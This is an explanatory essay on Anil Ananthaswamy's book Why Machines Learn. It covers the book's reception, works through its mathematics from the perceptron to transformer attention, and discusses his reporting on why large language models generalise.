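# Anil Ananthaswamy on the mathematics, limits and risks of machine learning

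## The writer, the book and its readers

Anil Ananthaswamy is an Indian-American science journalist who writes about physics, neuroscience and machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. His fourth popular science book, *Why Machines Learn*, came out in July 2024. In it he teaches general readers the mathematics behind machine learning, including the equations, which few writers for that audience attempt.

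Ananthaswamy studied electrical and electronics engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and took a master's degree at the University of Washington, according to *Meet Anil Ananthaswamy* (2020), from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT. He worked as a software engineer in the 1990s and wrote short stories at home. A chance meeting with someone who had attended the science communication course at the University of California, Santa Cruz led him to take it too. After graduating in 2000, he interned at New Scientist, a London weekly, and has worked with the magazine ever since, for a time as deputy news editor. He also writes for Quanta, an online magazine of science and mathematics, where parts of the book's last chapter and epilogue first appeared.

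Ananthaswamy spent 2019–20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Knight fellowship, which gives journalists an academic year to study. Until April 2025 he was journalist-in-residence at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2026 he joined the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras as a Professor of Practice, a title for people who come from a profession rather than from academic research.

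### How the book came about

Around 2015 Ananthaswamy noticed that more and more of his stories, on astronomy or medicine, involved machine learning. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the *Mindscape* podcast in November 2025 that when he wrote about particle physics, he knew he could not do any himself. Machine learning was different because, as a former programmer, he could at least try it. He used the MIT fellowship to do so. Almost twenty years after he last wrote code, he took a Python programming class with teenagers, then built a small network to predict the positions of planets.

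Covid arrived towards the end of Ananthaswamy's fellowship, and he spent the lockdown watching lectures from Cornell and MIT. He singles out a 2018 course by Kilian Weinberger of Cornell, an unpolished recording of a professor talking to his students. He was studying for himself until he came across a short proof that the perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, always finds a solution if one exists. He then began looking for other theorems to build a history around.

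Ananthaswamy sent the proposal to Stephen Morrow, then his editor, in October 2020. He wrote on the social network Bluesky in May 2025 that he had been sure Morrow would turn down a book full of equations, but Morrow accepted it. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, two years after the proposal, and that timing explains a good deal about why the book treats some subjects at length and others thinly.

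### Weights, networks and training

Ananthaswamy (2024), in *Why Machines Learn*, starts with a table of four rows and asks the reader to find the pattern. Each row has two inputs and an output: 4 and 2 give 8, 1 and 2 give 5, 0 and 5 give 10, 2 and 1 give 4. The output is the first input plus twice the second. In symbols:

y = w1x1 + w2x2, where w1 = 1 and w2 = 2

The multipliers w1 and w2 are called weights. Most people can find two weights by eye but would struggle with nine inputs. In machine learning, "learning" means using a procedure to work out the weights from the examples. The weights then give answers for cases that were not in the table, so inputs of 5 and 2 give 9. The same equation can crudely estimate the price of a house if the inputs are its floor area and number of bedrooms. Ananthaswamy mentions in passing that other formulas would also fit the four rows. This applies to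 larger systems too, since a finite set of examples never fully determines the rule.

A neural network consists of many connected units called artificial neurons. Biological neurons inspired the design, but the units only do arithmetic. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the total. In the earliest networks, the output was 1 if the total passed a threshold and −1 if it did not. Modern networks arrange the units in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

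Training means adjusting a network's weights. To train a network to tell cats from dogs, people first label a large collection of pictures, which becomes the training data. The weights start as random numbers, so the first answers are wrong. The training program measures how wrong they are (the loss), changes each weight a little in the direction that would reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection until the answers are good enough. Someone who later gives the network a new picture uses the trained weights without changing them.

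A large language model is a very large neural network that its makers first train to predict the next piece of text. In his talks, Ananthaswamy uses the example "The dog ate my homework". The makers hide the last word and feed in the other four, and the network returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The correct answer would be 1 for "homework" and 0 for every other word. The loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one, and training changes the weights to reduce that loss. The text already contains the missing word, so nobody has to label the data. A company can therefore automate the training and run it on text from across the internet, which takes months. Ananthaswamy told Carroll that the leading models have close to a trillion weights, though outsiders do not know the exact figures.

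### Equations in the text, proofs in the codas

Ananthaswamy uses history to connect the book's ideas. A typical episode, which he also told Carroll, is about Bernard Widrow, a young Stanford professor in the late 1950s, and Ted Hoff, a student who knocked on his door looking for a research project. Within about two hours at the blackboard, they had an algorithm for training an artificial neuron. The university's supply rooms had closed by then, on a Friday evening, so they bought parts at an electronics shop and had a working neuron in hardware by Monday morning. The story gives readers a reason to care about the algorithm before they reach the algebra.

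The equations stay in the main text. In *Anil Ananthaswamy*, an interview, the physicist and podcaster Brian Keating said there were more than 400 of them and doubted whether he could recommend the audiobook over print. Most full proofs are in codas at the ends of chapters. Ananthaswamy opens the perceptron coda by telling readers that they can skip it and still follow the rest, but adds that he would not have written the book without this proof. He borrowed this from Somerset Maugham, who says much the same about a chapter of his novel *The Razor's Edge*. The proofs also explain the title, since Ananthaswamy sees algorithms as the "how" of machine learning and the mathematics as the "why". He admitted to Keating that this distinction is a writer's conceit and that the Nobel laureate David Gross had not accepted it.

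Ananthaswamy repeats himself often, and on purpose. In the prologue he compares his own study to the training of a network, which passes over the same data many times and improves a little each time. He therefore returns to ideas later in the book, sometimes in the same words.

In *How Did We Get Here?*, a summary he wrote for the Next Big Idea Club, Ananthaswamy compared the book to *The Theoretical Minimum*, the series in which the physicist Leonard Susskind teaches the least mathematics a reader needs for classical or quantum physics. Ananthaswamy considers the calculus, algebra and trigonometry that readers learned as students "more than enough" for his own book. The comparison is good and also a warning, because Susskind's books are closer to lecture courses than to ordinary popular science.

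In Sandhill's *Quick Answers to Quick Questions* (2025), an interview for a business readership, Ananthaswamy separated the mathematics needed to understand machine learning from the mathematics needed to design it. Understanding it well enough to choose a suitable algorithm or dataset takes basic linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and of grids of numbers called matrices), calculus, probability and statistics. Designers of new systems need much more, including calculus with many variables, ways of breaking a matrix into simpler parts, and information theory. He wrote the book for people who want to understand machine learning, but it includes some of the mathematics he lists for designers. One whole chapter is about principal component analysis, which breaks up a matrix to reduce data with many measurements to the few directions in which they vary most.

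### The reviews

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called the book "a masterpiece". In the full comment, on Ananthaswamy's website, Hinton praises him for making the mathematics accessible to people who know only the basics of the field. Hinton is poorly placed to judge that, because he has worked on neural networks for half a century, Ananthaswamy interviewed him for the book, and one of its longer chapters is about an algorithm he helped to devise. Some of the other praise also comes from publications with ties to Ananthaswamy. Penguin Random House, the publisher, quotes New Scientist ("a skillful primer") and *Shaastra*, a magazine from IIT Madras.

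The two American trade reviewers, who write largely for booksellers and librarians, disagreed about the book. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found it "demanding but rewarding", thought a strong background in statistics and calculus would help, and wanted more on the changes that AI will bring. (Ananthaswamy's website quotes this review as calling the book an "illuminating overview"; the reviewer wrote "challenging and illuminating".) The reviewer for Publishers Weekly, in April 2024, called it "impenetrable", predicted that it would defeat anyone without an advanced mathematics degree, and complained that Ananthaswamy never satisfactorily defines eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Principal component analysis depends on eigenvectors, so a reader who misses the definition will find the chapter on it hard.

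Matt Hodgson (2024) had the opposite experience when he reviewed the book for the magazine *Physics World* in *Goats, sports cars and game shows*. He found that Ananthaswamy gave simple examples just as questions arose, and recapped often enough to keep less prepared readers from getting lost. But many *Physics World* readers studied vectors and calculus long ago, and Hodgson too promises rewards only to "those who invest the time and effort".

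Ordinary readers are better evidence. On the Goodreads page for *Why Machines Learn*, 1,246 people had rated the book by 2026, and about 87% of them gave it four or five stars. People who choose a book full of equations and then rate it don't represent the public, so the written comments are more useful than the average rating. Erik Champenois, who was reminded of his school and college days, followed nearly every equation in the first half and then settled for the general train of thought. A reader named Pete put the mathematics at the level of the last years of school or the first years of university and doubted that people without it would gain much. The blogger jtmoulia (2025), in *How Machines Learn by Anil Ananthaswamy*, thought a high-school graduate could manage. Dubach, in *Book Review*, admitted that he had not absorbed all of it and took this as a sign that Ananthaswamy had not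 oversimplified the subject.

These comments make the *Publishers Weekly* verdict look too harsh, since readers don't need an advanced degree. The method works best for people who once learned some calculus and are willing to read slowly, including engineers and scientists from other fields. Readers with no mathematics can enjoy the history but will keep running into pages of algebra. One Goodreads reviewer asked why anyone would choose the book over the well-known online course by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which is a reasonable question for someone who wants to build systems. The reviews offer hardly any evidence of how well the book serves the politicians and policymakers Ananthaswamy also hopes to reach.

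### Is the last decade rushed?

Readers who otherwise liked the book most often complained about its coverage of recent work. Brad, on Goodreads in August 2024, wrote that the book "quickly flies through the last decade of deep learning" (machine learning with many-layered networks) at the very end. He gave the example of word2vec, an influential 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers, which the book mentions only in passing. Two other reviewers there found the treatment of language models or generative AI thin. jtmoulia remembered the book as stopping before generative models, though Ananthaswamy briefly discusses ChatGPT near the end.

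The table of contents allows a rough check. The main text of the hardback has 430 pages, six of which are the prologue.

| Chapters | Main subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The first learning machines and how to reduce their errors | 88 | 20% |
| 4–7 | Probability and methods that do not use neural networks | 147 | 34% |
| 8–10 | The revival of neural networks in the 1980s | 104 | 24% |
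| 11 | Networks that recognise images, up to about 2012 | 36 | 8% |
| 12 and epilogue | Why very large networks work, and language models | 49 | 11% |

The complaint is accurate. About a tenth of the book deals with the years after 2012, and methods without neural networks get three times as much room. The complaint is also fair, because the subtitle promises the mathematics "behind modern AI". The late start of the ChatGPT boom only partly excuses Ananthaswamy, because Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in 2017, three years before he proposed the book.

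The older material is still relevant, however. Developers still train language models with the method explained in chapter 10, and Ananthaswamy told Carroll that the mathematics is the same for four weights as for a trillion. He also says that machine learning is much more than ChatGPT, and a reader who wants to learn about the whole field will find chapters 4 to 7 useful. A reader who mainly wants to know how a chatbot works would be better served by the August 2025 paperback than the hardback, because Penguin Random House advertises a new afterword on the transformer in the paperback.

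## The mathematics he teaches, from one neuron to the transformer

Ananthaswamy begins by turning pictures into numbers. A black-and-white picture 20 pixels wide and 20 high has 400 pixels, and their values written in a row make a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Just as a vector with two entries marks a point on graph paper, one with 400 entries marks a point in a space of 400 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic works there. Handwritten 9s resemble one another, so their points should lie close together, and the 4s should form a cluster elsewhere. To tell a 9 from a 4, a program has to find a boundary between the two clusters and check which side a new picture falls on.

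Most of the arithmetic consists of dot products. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (4, 0)·(5, 5) = 4×5 + 0×5 = 20. Ananthaswamy also draws it as the length of one vector times the length of the shadow the other casts on it. Here the first vector is 4 units long and the second casts a shadow 5 units long, which again gives 20. A dot product is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, so its sign can sort points into two groups.

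### The perceptron's rule

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a teenage logician, described an artificial neuron in 1943, but a person had to set its threshold. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, designed one in the late 1950s that found its own weights from examples. His Mark I Perceptron learned to recognise letters from a 20-by-20-pixel camera. Rosenblatt's student George Nagy pointed out to Ananthaswamy that machines that read letters were already on sale. The Perceptron was new because it learned "by being zapped when it made a mistake".

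The perceptron takes the dot product of its weights w and the input x, and adds a number b, the bias, which shifts the boundary away from the origin. If the total is above zero the output is +1, and otherwise it is −1. The weights change only after a mistake:

new w = old w + yx, where y is the correct label, +1 or −1

Two points are enough to show how the rule works. Point A = (2, 1) has the label +1, and point B = (1, 2) has the label −1. The weights start at zero, and there is no bias term.

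| Point | Label | Weights | w·x | Output | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −1, wrong | (0, 0) + (2, 1) = (2, 1) |
| B | −1 | (2, 1) | 4 | +1, wrong | (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1) |
| A | +1 | (1, −1) | 1 | +1, right | no change |
| B | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 | −1, right | no change |

After two updates, the perceptron classifies both points correctly. The boundary is the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, with A on one side and B on the other.

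### The proof behind the book

Correcting the perceptron for one point can spoil its answer for another. But if the data are linearly separable, the convergence theorem guarantees that the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes, so the corrections eventually stop. In *Detour*, the blogger harbinger01 wrote out the book's proof step by step, first scaling down the inputs so that the longest has length 1. The version here follows the same steps without the scaling.

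Suppose some vector w* of length 1, possibly unknown, separates the two groups. Let γ, the margin, be the distance from its boundary to the nearest data point, and let R be the length of the longest input. The proof depends on how two quantities change over M mistakes.

- **Agreement with w\*.** Each update adds yx to the weights, so w·w* grows by y(x·w*). This is the distance of x from the correct boundary, which is at least γ. After M mistakes, w·w* is at least Mγ.
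- **Length of w.** The squared length of the new weights is |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|². The middle term is zero or negative, because the perceptron has just got x wrong, and the last is at most R². After M mistakes, |w|² is at most MR².

Since w* has length 1, w·w* can never exceed the length of w. So Mγ ≤ |w| ≤ R√M, and squaring and rearranging gives:

M ≤ R²/γ²

In the example, both points have length √5, so R² = 5. The best boundary is the diagonal, which lies 1/√2 from each point, so γ² = ½. The perceptron can therefore make at most 5 ÷ ½ = 10 mistakes, and it made two.

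This proof gave Ananthaswamy the idea for the book. He told Keating that in the 1950s a guarantee that an algorithm would find a solution in finite time was "like gold dust", and that this proof needs only simple linear algebra. He misspoke when he told Carroll that it puts "a lower bound" on the algorithm, because R²/γ² is an upper bound on the number of mistakes.

Minsky and Papert (1969), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were much less impressed. In *Perceptrons*, they called it "vacuous" to cite the theorem as assurance that a machine will learn. A real machine has a finite number of possible settings, so it could also find the right one by trying them all, and the important question is how long learning takes. The bound gives a partial answer, but it depends on the margin. Moving the points to (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) raises the bound from 10 to about 40,000. The bound covers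 the worst case, and the rule happens to separate even these two points after two updates. But Minsky and Papert found geometric tasks in which the learning time does grow faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. Ananthaswamy is right that the proof is beautiful, though readers could easily take it to mean that learning will be fast.

### A horse among the cats and dogs

The theorem also covers only the training data. The weights (1, −1) and (3, −2) both separate A from B, but the first pair classifies a new point at (5, 6) as −1 and the second classifies it as +1. Infinitely many boundaries fit in a gap between two groups, and the perceptron stops at the first one it reaches.

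Ananthaswamy gave Carroll the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs. Each picture is 1,000 pixels by 1,000, so it can be treated as a point in a million dimensions. If the program is then given a picture of a horse, that point must fall on one side of the boundary or the other, so the program labels the horse a cat or a dog. A large total doesn't rule out this mistake, because the horse may lie further from the boundary than any of the cats and dogs. Carroll suggested adding a category for horses. That works for horses, but the program will then label a cow as a cat, a dog or a horse.

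### Four points that no line can separate

Some data have no straight boundary at all. The standard example is XOR, short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Put circles at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and triangles at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each pair sits on a diagonal of a square. If a perceptron is to give +1 for the triangles and −1 for the circles, its weights and bias must satisfy four conditions:

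- for the triangles, w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0
- for the circles, b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions for the triangles gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding the two for the circles gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no line separates the triangles from the circles, and no amount of training will find one.

An extra coordinate solves the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* (2021), Ananthaswamy suggests one way to create it. If the sizes of the snout and the ears don't separate cats from dogs, the two can be multiplied to get a third measurement. For XOR, the product x1x2 is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points, so it lifts the circle at (1, 1) off the page. The sum x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 is then 1 for both triangles and 0 for both circles, and the flat plane where it equals ½ separates them.

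The extra coordinate has to suit the data. When Ananthaswamy described to Carroll a cluster of red dots inside a ring of green ones, he first proposed multiplying the coordinates, then doubted it and switched to adding their squares. He was right to switch, because the product is zero wherever the ring crosses an axis, as it is at the centre, while x1² + x2² is larger everywhere on the ring than inside it.

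### Kernels

Adding coordinates soon requires a lot of computation. A picture with 400 pixels has 80,200 squares and products of pairs, and products of three or four pixels would add millions more. Kernel methods avoid this computation because many algorithms need only the dot products between points, not the new coordinates themselves. In the example, the perceptron's final weights were A − B, so for any new point x, w·x = A·x − B·x. The perceptron therefore needs only a function that gives the dot products in the larger space.

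One such function is k(x, y) = (x·y)², where y is now a second vector and no longer a label. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5 and its square is 25. The long way is to turn each vector into three coordinates, (x1², √2x1x2, x2²):

- (1, 2) becomes (1, 2√2, 4)
- (3, 1) becomes (9, 3√2, 1)
- their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25

The two answers always agree because multiplying out (x1y1 + x2y2)² gives the same three terms. For a 400-pixel picture, the short way takes 401 multiplications and doesn't require writing down any of the 80,200 coordinates. One of those coordinates is the product x1x2, so a perceptron with a bias and this kernel can also solve XOR.

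Some kernels correspond to a space with infinitely many dimensions, where, as Ananthaswamy told Carroll, a separating hyperplane is guaranteed. This guarantee, too, is about the training data, and a boundary flexible enough to separate any set of points will also separate mislabelled ones. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Labs partly addressed this problem with the support vector machine, which uses a kernel and picks the boundary with the widest margin instead of the first that works. By the early 2000s, according to Quanta Magazine, researchers were using these machines to recognise handwriting and compare proteins, and they dominated the field until 2012.

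Extra dimensions can also make classification harder. An older method, nearest neighbours, classifies a new picture by the labels of the training pictures closest to it, so it works only if some pictures are much closer than others. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are about 0.52 apart on average, and the distance typically varies by about half of that. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, the average is about 12.9 and the typical variation is less than 2% of it. Random points are then almost equally far apart, which is why Ananthaswamy presents high dimensions as both a curse and a tool.

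### Why research on neural networks stalled

A second layer of neurons also solves XOR. The network gets a hidden unit, meaning one between the inputs and the output, that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals the product x1x2, so the output unit can use the formula above. *Learning Internal Representations* (Rumelhart, 1986) shows such a network with a single hidden unit. These networks were difficult to train because the perceptron rule requires the correct output of each unit, and the labels don't include one for hidden units.

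Ananthaswamy told Carroll and Keating that Minsky and Papert had proved in 1969 that single-layer networks couldn't solve XOR, and had insinuated, without proof, that networks with more layers would fail too. Funding then dried up, he said, and the first "AI winter" followed. He told Carroll that part of this was a legend and that he did not know whether there had been anything underhand, but he left out these caveats with Keating.

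The story simplifies the mathematics as well as the history. A perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense first passes the picture through a set of fixed detectors and then adds up their weighted results. If one detector covers both inputs, it can compute their product, which makes XOR easy. The harder cases concerned properties of whole figures. Minsky and Papert proved, for example, that if each detector covers only a small region, no choice of weights lets the perceptron determine whether a figure is connected. Their proof used four long figures and the same argument as for XOR. Changing either end of a disconnected figure connects it, but changing both ends leaves it disconnected. Each change must raise the weighted total for the perceptron to classify the figure as connected, so both changes together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected too.

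Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had already experimented with perceptrons, with "generally disappointing" results. They were hardly neutral, but if they were right, the trouble began before their book. The Open University in Britain adds that the funding cuts hit almost every kind of AI research that relied on US government money. A book about perceptrons can't explain cuts that broad, though it may still have hurt neural networks in particular. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of online course notes, the main US funder moved its money to AI based on logic and explicit rules, and the book was only one of several causes.

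### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Ananthaswamy traces modern training more to Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who built an artificial neuron over a weekend, than to Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt's perceptron rule makes the same correction whether an answer is slightly or badly wrong. Widrow and Hoff changed the weights in proportion to the error, which is a rough form of gradient descent, the method that trains modern networks by gradually lowering the loss.

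With several layers, a program must also work out how much each early weight contributed to the loss. The chain rule of calculus does this by multiplying the slopes of all the steps between that weight and the loss. This doesn't work with a hard threshold, because its slope is undefined where the output jumps from 0 to 1 and zero everywhere else. A small change to an early weight then usually has no effect on the loss, so the program can't tell which way to adjust the weight. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve whose slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

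Take the smallest possible chain, with one hidden unit. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0, so the hidden unit gives σ(0) = 0.5. The second weight is 1, so the output is 0.5. The correct output is 1, and the loss, the square of the error, is 0.25. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works towards the input:

- If the output rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1.
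- The second weight multiplies 0.5, so its slope is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
- For the first weight, the chain passes through the second weight (1), the slope of the sigmoid (0.25) and the input (2), so its slope is −1 × 1 × 0.25 × 2 = −0.5.

Both slopes are negative, so both weights should increase. A step of 0.1 times the slope takes them to 0.05 and 1.05. The output rises to about 0.55 and the loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. With a hard threshold, the factor of 0.25 in the chain would be 0, or undefined exactly at the jump, and the first weight would never change. A large network repeats this calculation for every weight, which is practical because the program reuses the slopes already computed for later layers. Ananthaswamy says that every step must be differentiable, which is slightly too strict. Many later networks use a function with a sharp corner, and they train well because the function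 has a nonzero slope on one side.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986, in a paper of about three and a half pages. Ananthaswamy gives them the main credit but says the ideas were already around. According to Liu's *Backstory of Backpropagation*, Seppo Linnainmaa had the calculation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed it in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982, the year Rumelhart reinvented it.

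### Does randomness rescue the search?

Ananthaswamy pictures the loss as a landscape with one dimension for each weight. If the landscape were a bowl, gradient descent would always reach the bottom. The landscape of a network with many layers has hills and valleys, and a program that only goes downhill could get stuck in a local minimum, a dip that is not the lowest point. In practice developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Ananthaswamy compared this to "a drunkard's walk" and told Keating that the randomness seems to let training escape local minima.

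That intuition is reasonable, but his earlier reporting suggests another explanation. In Quanta Magazine in 2021 he described networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Several groups had proved around 2018 that, from suitable random starting weights, such a network behaves like a kernel method throughout its training. If training is viewed as a search among functions instead of weights, the landscape is a bowl, and plain gradient descent reaches the bottom without randomness in its steps. The proof assumes that each weight hardly changes, which isn't true of many real networks, and Chiyuan Zhang of Google told him that "some dots" still needed connecting. Even so, it suggests that very wide networks may escape bad minima largely because of their size. Small batches also need much less computation per step, which would be reason enough to use them. Neither account explains why overparameterised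 networks do well on new data.

### Attention and the missing homework

Ananthaswamy also uses "The dog ate my homework" to explain the transformer. A program that saw only "my" might continue with "poem", he told Carroll, and one that saw "ate my" would probably choose "lunch" or "dinner". The clue to "homework" is "dog", two places before "my". The network first turns each of the four words into a vector, perhaps with a thousand entries. Attention then changes the vector for "my" so that it carries information about "dog" and "ate".

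He gave Carroll no formula, only the remark that it is "very neat matrix math". The formula is in the 2017 Google paper, *Attention Is All You Need*:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Three matrices of learned weights turn each word's vector into a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V hold these vectors, with one row per word. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Each dot product is a score for how relevant one word is to another. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, so the formula divides them by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V then gives each word a weighted average of the values.

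Suppose that d is 4 and that the query for "my" has these dot products with the four keys:

| | The | dog | ate | my |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Divided by √4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share after softmax | 8% | 61% | 22% | 8% |

The result for "my" is then 61% the value of "dog", 22% that of "ate" and 8% each of the other two. A transformer does this several times in parallel, adds the results to the old vectors, passes them through an ordinary neural network and repeats the process over many layers. It then computes the probabilities for the next word from the final vector for "my", the last word. These probabilities always add up to 1, so there is always a most likely next word, just as there was always an answer for the horse. Ananthaswamy starts his explanation of hallucination from this fact.

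Training uses backpropagation as before. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct word, so it is about 4.6 if "homework" gets 1% and 0.7 if it gets 50%. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, adjusts the three matrices until they connect "my" with "dog", because that lowers the loss.

This spoken explanation also leaves things out. Ananthaswamy hides only the last word, but developers train a language model on every position at once, so it also learns from this sentence to predict "dog" from "The" and "ate" from "The dog". When the model predicts a word, they block it from using that word or any later one. They also have to add information about word order, because the formula alone scores two words the same way wherever they appear. The model works with tokens, which are often pieces of words. These omissions don't change his main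 point that a transformer is built from dot products, weighted sums and gradient descent.

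## His reporting on what language models understand

Ananthaswamy's articles for Quanta on language models deal with a puzzle that the mathematics in his book does not solve. A network with enough weights can fit its training data perfectly, including any wrong labels. Classical statistics predicted that such a network would memorise the data and do badly on new cases. But when researchers kept building larger networks, the networks did better on new cases as well. Ananthaswamy told Keating that this was an experimental discovery with no theory behind it, and that he did not think there was any consensus on why it happens.

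### Why large networks do more than memorise

The explanation he mentioned to Keating is implicit regularisation. Developers regularise a model by adding a penalty for complicated solutions. Regularisation is implicit when training favours simple solutions without such a penalty.

The table at the start of his book can show how this works. If we keep only the row in which inputs of 1 and 2 give 5, the model has two weights and one example, so it is overparameterised. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the inputs, so the weights stay in the proportion 1 to 2 and end at (1, 2). This is the shortest vector that fits, although the loss has no term that favours short vectors. The same weights also happen to fit the rest of the table.

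That was luck, because with only the row in which 4 and 2 give 8, the same procedure ends at (1.6, 0.8), which is wrong for two of the other three rows. The lucky case, in which a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well, is called *benign overfitting*. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), mathematicians have proved that the shortest solution in linear regression can predict almost as well as possible, but only if the data meet certain conditions.

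A related effect is double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak around the size at which it can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. At the peak, hardly any solutions fit the data, so training may end in a bad one, whereas many solutions fit in a larger model. Ananthaswamy told Keating that older methods, including kernel methods, had shown hints of the same behaviour, but few people had followed them up.

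Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that decades-old theory already covers these effects. One of its results is a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and P is the probability that a rule chosen before training assigns to the final model. The rule can give higher probability to models that compress into smaller files, in which case ln(1/P) is about 0.69 times the file size in bits. If a classifier trained on 10 million examples compresses to a million bits, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new examples is at most 19 percentage points above its training error. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. A network that had memorised random labels would not compress well, so the bound would be too loose to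 be useful.

This explains why a network that has found a simple solution generalises. It doesn't fully explain why training finds such solutions in very large networks, and Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), citing simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and simple laws found by experiment. But they write that understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. Ananthaswamy's caution therefore still held in 2026.

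The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. It doesn't apply when a network trained only on three-digit numbers is given four-digit ones, and much of the disagreement about language models concerns cases of that kind.

### A theory of combined skills

In 2021 Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that combines text it has seen "without any reference to meaning". In *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (Quanta Magazine, January 2024), Ananthaswamy reported that Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind had challenged this view.

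Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, do not try to analyse training. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to experiments. One of them is:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text in tokens. The 1.61 is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, has a loss of about 1.86, of which 0.25 is avoidable. Making both numbers ten times larger reduces the loss by less than 7%, to 1.73, but it halves the avoidable part, and the rest of the argument depends on this.

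1. **Avoidable loss reflects misunderstanding.** If city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a human reader knows who "they" are. A model that gives each group a probability of 50% has an avoidable loss of about 0.7 on that question. Arora and Goyal assume that avoidable loss closely tracks mistakes on multiple-choice questions of this sort.
2. **Each text requires a random set of skills.** Draw the texts as one row of dots and the skills as another, and join each text to the skills a reader needs for it. A model is competent at a skill if it succeeds on most of the texts joined to it.
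3. **Fewer failed texts mean more skills.** Because the lines are random, a small set of failed texts can't account for a large share of the lines from many different skills. This holds whichever texts the model fails on, so it must be competent at most skills.
4. **Pairs of skills follow.** Suppose the model fails on 10% of texts, and tenfold growth cuts this to 5%. Now join the texts in pairs. At most 10% of the pairs contain a failure, so the model handles pairs of skills as well as it used to handle single ones. Another tenfold growth extends this to sets of four.

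Ananthaswamy then explains why most combinations must be new to the model. He writes that there are about 1 trillion ways to combine four of 1,000 skills, but this counts every set 24 times, once for each order. The correct figure is about 41 billion. A large training corpus may itself contain tens of billions of sentences, so this count alone doesn't show that most combinations are new. Arora and Goyal have tens of thousands of skills in mind, and even 10,000 would give over 400 trillion sets, which makes the argument much stronger.

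Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, told Ananthaswamy that the assumptions were "not crazy by any means". The argument depends most on the assumption of random mixing, although real texts tend to use related skills together. Arora and Goyal also state that their measure of competence does not cover texts from a different distribution.

### The Skill-Mix test

Arora, Goyal and others then tested whether models could write text that combined skills. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They picked a topic and several skills at random and asked a model for a short text on that topic showing every skill, with one sentence fewer than the number of skills. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to do this with four skills.

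GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the table shows the share of combinations on which at least one attempt got full marks. Under the strictest grading, the researchers left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it.

| Number of skills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard grading | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
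| GPT-4, strictest grading | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, standard grading | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
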